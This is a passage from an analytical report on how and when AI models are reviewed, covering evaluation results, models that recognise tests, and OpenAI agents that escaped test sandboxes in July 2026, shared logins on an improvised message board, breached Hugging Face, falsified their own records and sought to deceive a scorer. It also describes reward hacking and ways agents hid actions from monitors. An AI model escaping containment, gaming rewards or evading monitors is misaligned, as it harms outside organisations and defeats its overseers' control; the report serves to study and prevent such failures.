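These rates also describe the model without its usual safeguards, which AISI thinks would probably have blocked much of what it saw. If the safeguards stopped a hypothetical 95% of the attacks, about 1.5% of runs would still include one. The test conditions were also deliberately difficult, so neither rate estimates how often an ordinary user's agent would attack someone.

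### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI also tested whether Astra stayed within its task. The company took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of text called a flag, and planted a second copy of the flag in the surrounding test equipment, where the model was not permitted to look. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra, the newer model, never did.

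| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked the bait in the test equipment | 55.4% | 0% |
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A reviewer with only OpenAI's test would conclude that Astra respects its limits much better than Sol, and one with only AISI's test would conclude the opposite. Both results can be correct, because Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone but not strangers' software. OpenAI built its test after agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and says that Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra still looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

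Both organisations had designed their tests around a failure that had already happened. Such tests are a sensible way to check whether a known fault is gone, but a new version can fail in a way that no earlier incident suggested, as Waymo's school-bus error shows. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent, open question.

### Results that appear after release

AISI published the 29.2% figure on 28 September, 25 days after the release. OpenAI's system card included AISI's earlier figures on release day, so the company knew about the behaviour when it decided to go ahead. It is unclear whether OpenAI had also seen the higher figure by then. Customers had not, so for those 25 days they decided which tools to give Astra without knowing it.

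Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a well-protected company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release and 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's.

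The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra could break into any well-run company. OpenAI had also warned customers from the start that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Even so, a company planning its defences in September would have found the December result useful.

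Some delay of this kind is unavoidable, since careful testing takes time and developers want to release models quickly. A government could require developers to wait a minimum period between giving a model to testers and releasing it, but none of the five regimes in the table appears to do so. Without such a requirement, a test before release may inform the developer's decision but come too late to inform anyone else's.

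### When a model recognises a test

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave more carefully than usual, as a driver might with an examiner in the car. The model often states that it is being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Crash tests don't have this problem because a car cannot detect that it is in one.

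Suppose a model recognises a share s of its test runs. It misbehaves at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others. The tester observes

o = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

The tester wants to know b, the rate of misbehaviour in tests the model does not recognise, rather than a, the rate in tests it does recognise, because b is the better guide to how the model behaves when it believes that its actions are real. If the model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, a is zero and b = o ÷ (1 − s), where o is the observed rate across all tests and s is the share of tests the model recognises. An observed rate of 1% then means that b is 2% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 10% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no information about b.

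Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. At maximum reasoning effort, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, the share was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

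Recognising a test as a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its supply-chain result, because Astra may have attacked only when it believed nobody could be hurt. If Astra recognised half of the runs, the observed attack rate of 29.2% is compatible with any value of b, the attack rate in unrecognised runs, from zero to 58.4%. The value would be zero if all the attacks took place in runs that Astra had recognised as simulations, and 58.4% if none did.

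That uncertainty does not excuse the model's behaviour, because a model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is dangerous if its beliefs are sometimes wrong. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly declared parts of a real environment to be simulated and then acted outside their limits.

Testers can try to make the simulation more convincing. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had once given to Codex and let Astra and Sol each take the next turn. The monitoring software flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra, 53% less often than the 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI showed another model a real record beside Astra's simulated one, that model picked the simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

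They can also set aside the runs in which a model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra's advantage over Sol was about 57%, so recognising tests doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But this method works only if the model writes down that it has noticed the test. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of recognising tests. A test that looks realistic this year may therefore be less useful next year.

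### Harm before release

METR objects to tying review to public release, mainly because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. METR says thieves could steal the weights, or employees could misuse a powerful model that the public does not know exists. It also says the model itself could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company.

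Theft is the clearest example of a risk that exists before public release, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how models behave. Stopping internal use ends the risk that employees will misuse a model, and closing public access ends the risk from customers. But stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. METR therefore wants companies to secure the weights before they build more powerful models. It also recommends forecasts of the next model's abilities, tests before widespread internal use, better monitoring and more openness about unreleased models.

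METR wrote this when there was little public evidence of models causing trouble during development, but more has since emerged. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training, designed to work offline, used a gap in the company's network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, and the episode seems to have done little damage. But a pre-release review could not have prevented it, because OpenAI was not about to release the model.

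OpenAI has since accepted part of METR's argument in practice. Its staff may not use an Astra model internally until the model has passed a set of alignment tests, and their use is then restricted for a period. The company also monitors all Astra models that use tools, including during training. It introduced many of these controls only after the July intrusion.

METR says that testing models before release is probably necessary, because it can prevent harm by customers, but argues that it is insufficient. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the essay's title suggests, and is mostly about where to spend limited time and money.

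### Whether "deployment" includes internal use

A law that regulates "deployment" may already cover a company's internal use of its own model, depending on how courts read the word. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report, reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some texts explicitly included internal use.

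Stix and colleagues expect companies to increasingly keep their most advanced models for internal use, because they may gain more by using a model to speed up their own research than by selling access to it. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to the company's systems.

The legal finding shows that a regulator could argue for the wider reading, but not that a court would accept it, and a company facing a fine would argue for the narrower one. Legislators can remove the doubt by writing separate duties for internal use, as California did five months later in SB 53. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which rules out the wider reading, but it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must send summaries of their assessments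 of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

New York's first version instead counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training and testing. Those exceptions would have excluded the activities in which OpenAI's agents caused trouble.

The EU's position on models used only inside a company is less clear. Under the AI Act, the duties on a model that a company sells cover its whole life, including development. But the Act's introductory text exempts a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose a company never sells a model but uses it to write most of the code for the next one, which it does sell. A regulator could call the first model essential to the second. The company could reply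 that it was not essential, because its engineers might have written the code themselves.

### Reviewing an unfinished model

One objection to METR is that earlier review examines an unfinished model, and further training can change the model in ways that matter for safety. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own chain of thought increased during one stage of training, so an early check of whether monitors could rely on that reasoning would have been too reassuring. Early tests can also overstate the risk, because developers may not yet have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. If outside testers get only three days with a nearly finished model, adding more reviews could also leave less time for each.

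This is a good reason not to treat an early pass as approval for release, but a weaker reason to skip early review, because the two reviews have different purposes. Before release, a reviewer assesses how the finished model will behave with millions of users. During training, the reviewer only needs to know whether the current version can safely use the tools it has been given in a closed environment.

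A developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. AISI's description of safety cases covers training as well as deployment. For a training run, much of the argument would concern the network, the monitoring and how fast someone can stop the run, and that evidence doesn't become outdated just because the model is unfinished.

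A reviewer also has to decide how often to repeat the tests. If a model's score on a test of hacking ability rises by g points a week, and the next test is T weeks away, the score will rise by about g × T before anyone measures it again. A developer who wants stronger safeguards in place by the time the score reaches K should therefore add them once a test gives a score above

K − g × T.

Suppose the limit is 50 points, the score rises by two points a week and tests take place every four weeks. A model that scores 45 today could reach 53 before the next test, so the developer should add the safeguards at any score above 42. Testing every week would raise that figure to 48. The EU's code similarly has companies run lighter tests at set points during development. Scores don't always rise steadily, though, so a cautious developer would leave a wider margin.

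Cutting off a model's internet access protects outsiders from every version of the model, whatever its latest score, so this limit does not depend on a forecast. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their access. A reviewer still has to check that the connection is closed, since OpenAI had also intended the model of 20 September to work offline.

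## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which happened during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack so that it could choose suitable safeguards. It never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a review just before release would not have covered it.

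The test used ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access and switched off its hacking classifiers. The agents could still download software from an internal server, and many of them shared one login for it.

### What people knew at the time

In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became an unplanned message board.

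| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server during an ExploitGym test | A security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover and shut the server down |
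| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with a rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | A new alert led OpenAI to the evidence, and it told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

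The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and copied four private code repositories. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI learned that its own agents had probably caused the incident.

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the break-in, the first more than six weeks earlier. After the third, it removed the shared login, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests within two days. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response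 Failure* (2026) similarly points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

### How many agents took part, and why

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% joined the attack.

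Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved.

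The two investigations disagree about the agents' motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) gave a similar account in July. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already calculated the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check that they had captured them in the intended way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face that would help them deceive the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

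METR's explanation seems better supported, because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain. The difference between the explanations affects the remedy, because removing every answer key from the internet would not have stopped agents that were looking for information about the scorer.

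METR's investigation mostly covered the week from 7 to 13 July. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's response, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Even so, the account of who saw which warning and why the tests continued comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

Some agents also tampered with their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent made it look as if it had run a different command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use. The fingerprints that Ng and colleagues propose for coding agents would reveal later changes to a record, but not an entry that was false from the start. An investigator therefore needs a second record from a system the agent cannot control,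 such as the network.

### A test that was itself dangerous

OpenAI ran the evaluation to inform a later decision about safeguards. It considered the evaluation safe because it assumed the sandbox would confine any damage to OpenAI's own test equipment. The €50 card in the purchasing example works because the agent cannot change the card's limit. By contrast, the sandbox's limit depended on software, and the evaluation tested how well the agents could attack software.

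Anyone testing a model's hacking ability has to choose a strong enough sandbox before knowing how capable the model is, since the test is meant to find that out. A sensible precaution is to build the sandbox for a much stronger model than the tester expects, and to begin with a few agents.

A rare failure becomes likely when many agents run at once, and it can spread if they communicate. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, 1% of them try to escape, and 1% of those attempts succeed. The company should expect two escapes. But if the first agent to escape posts its method where the others can read it, all 200 that try may succeed. In July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins and posted them on the message board for the other agents.

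The best time for a review was probably just before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had just taken over a server during the same test, so a reviewer would not have needed to predict how a new model behaves. The reviewer could have asked OpenAI to remove the unsolved tasks or the shared server, or to run far fewer agents. Stopping the test on 27 June would have been even simpler. The monitoring worked that day, but the people who received the alert misjudged it.

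### Two related incidents

On 20 July, the day OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, it described a different problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It then wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

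OpenAI restored limited access after replaying a small set of the sessions where the model had misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were all low severity. Review before deployment was little help with these failures because nobody had yet thought to test for them. Review during use revealed them, and fewer people were affected because only a few staff had access.

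Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The most useful review would have been a check of the test settings before testing began. A second engineer could have tried to reach an outside address from the test environment, much as a second technician could have found the missed server at Knight Capital. Regular audits of the network logs would not have prevented the first breach, but they might have revealed it before the summer.

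Testing the connection beforehand works better against wrong settings than against undiscovered software flaws. The Hugging Face intrusion involved undiscovered flaws, so such a test might have shown that everything was closed.

### Pauses and new rules for test environments

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restored the work one task at a time. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

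OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. That run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

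The August post also introduced stricter monitoring. Software now checks the activity of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during any RL training or evaluation with tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

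Anthropic made changes too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a research model in training reached a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October.

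Governments have mostly offered advice on testing. On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cyber security, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that test the hacking ability of AI models, especially with safeguards reduced or switched off. It recommends that they:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
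- give agents few permissions, and logins that expire quickly and are easy to revoke
- rehearse an emergency shutdown
- use what they learn from incidents to improve later tests

The second item would have ruled out OpenAI's long-lived shared login, and the last describes what the company should have done between 27 June and 7 July. The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, so it treats starting a test as a decision that needs its own approval, which the rules on releasing models generally don't do.

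The guidance also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. OpenAI's figures support this. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product reduced attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in July, up to seven might still have attacked, and one would have been enough to find a way in and share it.

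### What a safety case for training would have to show

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

Safety cases come from industries like these, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The idea of applying them to the training of AI models dates back to at least 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

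OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. A safety case for a particular run would therefore need evidence for three claims, one about each.

A safety case would have to show, among other things, that training does not teach the model to break out. In an earlier run, OpenAI told an agent to set the time on a social media post, but the agent's tools could not do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later found that such behaviour had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. The safety case would therefore have to show that developers have removed impossible tasks, that the scoring penalises such shortcuts and that the behaviour is not increasing.

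Another claim is that the model could not get out of the sandbox if it tried. To test this, the guidelines recommend that developers have versions of the model from the run itself attack the sandbox and every service it can reach. These attacks provide much better evidence than a network diagram, because the July agents used a server that OpenAI had included on purpose.

The developer must also show that people could stop the run before serious harm occurred. That requires

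time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm,

with each time counted from the escape or from the end of the step before. OpenAI replayed the July records with its new monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even with 30 minutes to decide, staff would have had more than 29 hours to stop the test.

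The September escape left a smaller margin for error. A person began examining the alert within three minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours. A model that could do serious damage in an hour would have had time to do it. The July replay is also a favourable test of the monitoring, since OpenAI built it after learning what the agents had done.

The guidelines cover RL training but not the use of a model inside or outside the company, and the July intrusion happened during an evaluation. A safety case for the research model's training might have exposed the message board in May, but to prevent a repeat of the intrusion, developers should also write safety cases for dangerous evaluations.

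### Who would judge it

In November, OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names two bodies that may be involved. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the process.

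Both bodies are part of OpenAI, although the company describes the committee's oversight as independent. They can see confidential evidence and act quickly, which matters when a run is paused. But a pause costs OpenAI money and delays its work, while the people harmed by a bad decision may work elsewhere, as those at Hugging Face did. Shavell argues for this reason that precautions should not be left entirely to the firm.

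An outside judge may not exist for some time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but it is unclear whether the body would assess individual training runs. METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of serious incidents and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. That is too slow to approve each run, but the findings could show whether a company's earlier safety cases were accurate.

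### Was it only a failure of containment?

Someone could reasonably object that none of this paperwork is necessary. The agents could not have harmed Hugging Face without reaching the internet, so OpenAI needed its engineers to build a better sandbox. With a closed network, the engineers also don't have to predict the model's behaviour. OpenAI has accepted much of this argument and now trains its frontier models with no live internet access.

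Engineers had already repaired the sandbox once. They rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, but at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. In September, after weeks of further security work, another model got out because of an incorrect setting. Better engineering helps, but a company doesn't know whether a repair is enough until someone tests it.

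OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. If training keeps rewarding a model for finding ways around obstacles, the model gets better at it and the sandbox becomes harder for engineers to secure.

The objection is right about what an earlier review should examine. In July, asking what would happen if the package server failed would have achieved more than trying to predict a new model's intentions. The reviewers at Knight Capital never asked the same question about their router. A reviewer who asked it about the package server might still have missed the unknown flaw, but could have insisted on a second barrier behind the server. Engineering and review are therefore hard to separate, because someone has to decide before the agents start whether the engineers' work is good enough.

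Events since September support this view. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its strengthened research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which the company acknowledges that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

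METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses on 22 October, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said to them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

Attacking the sandbox with capable agents is probably the best way to find such flaws, but it carries the same risk as the July test because the agents may succeed. OpenAI's guidelines therefore also call for a safety analysis before these attacks.
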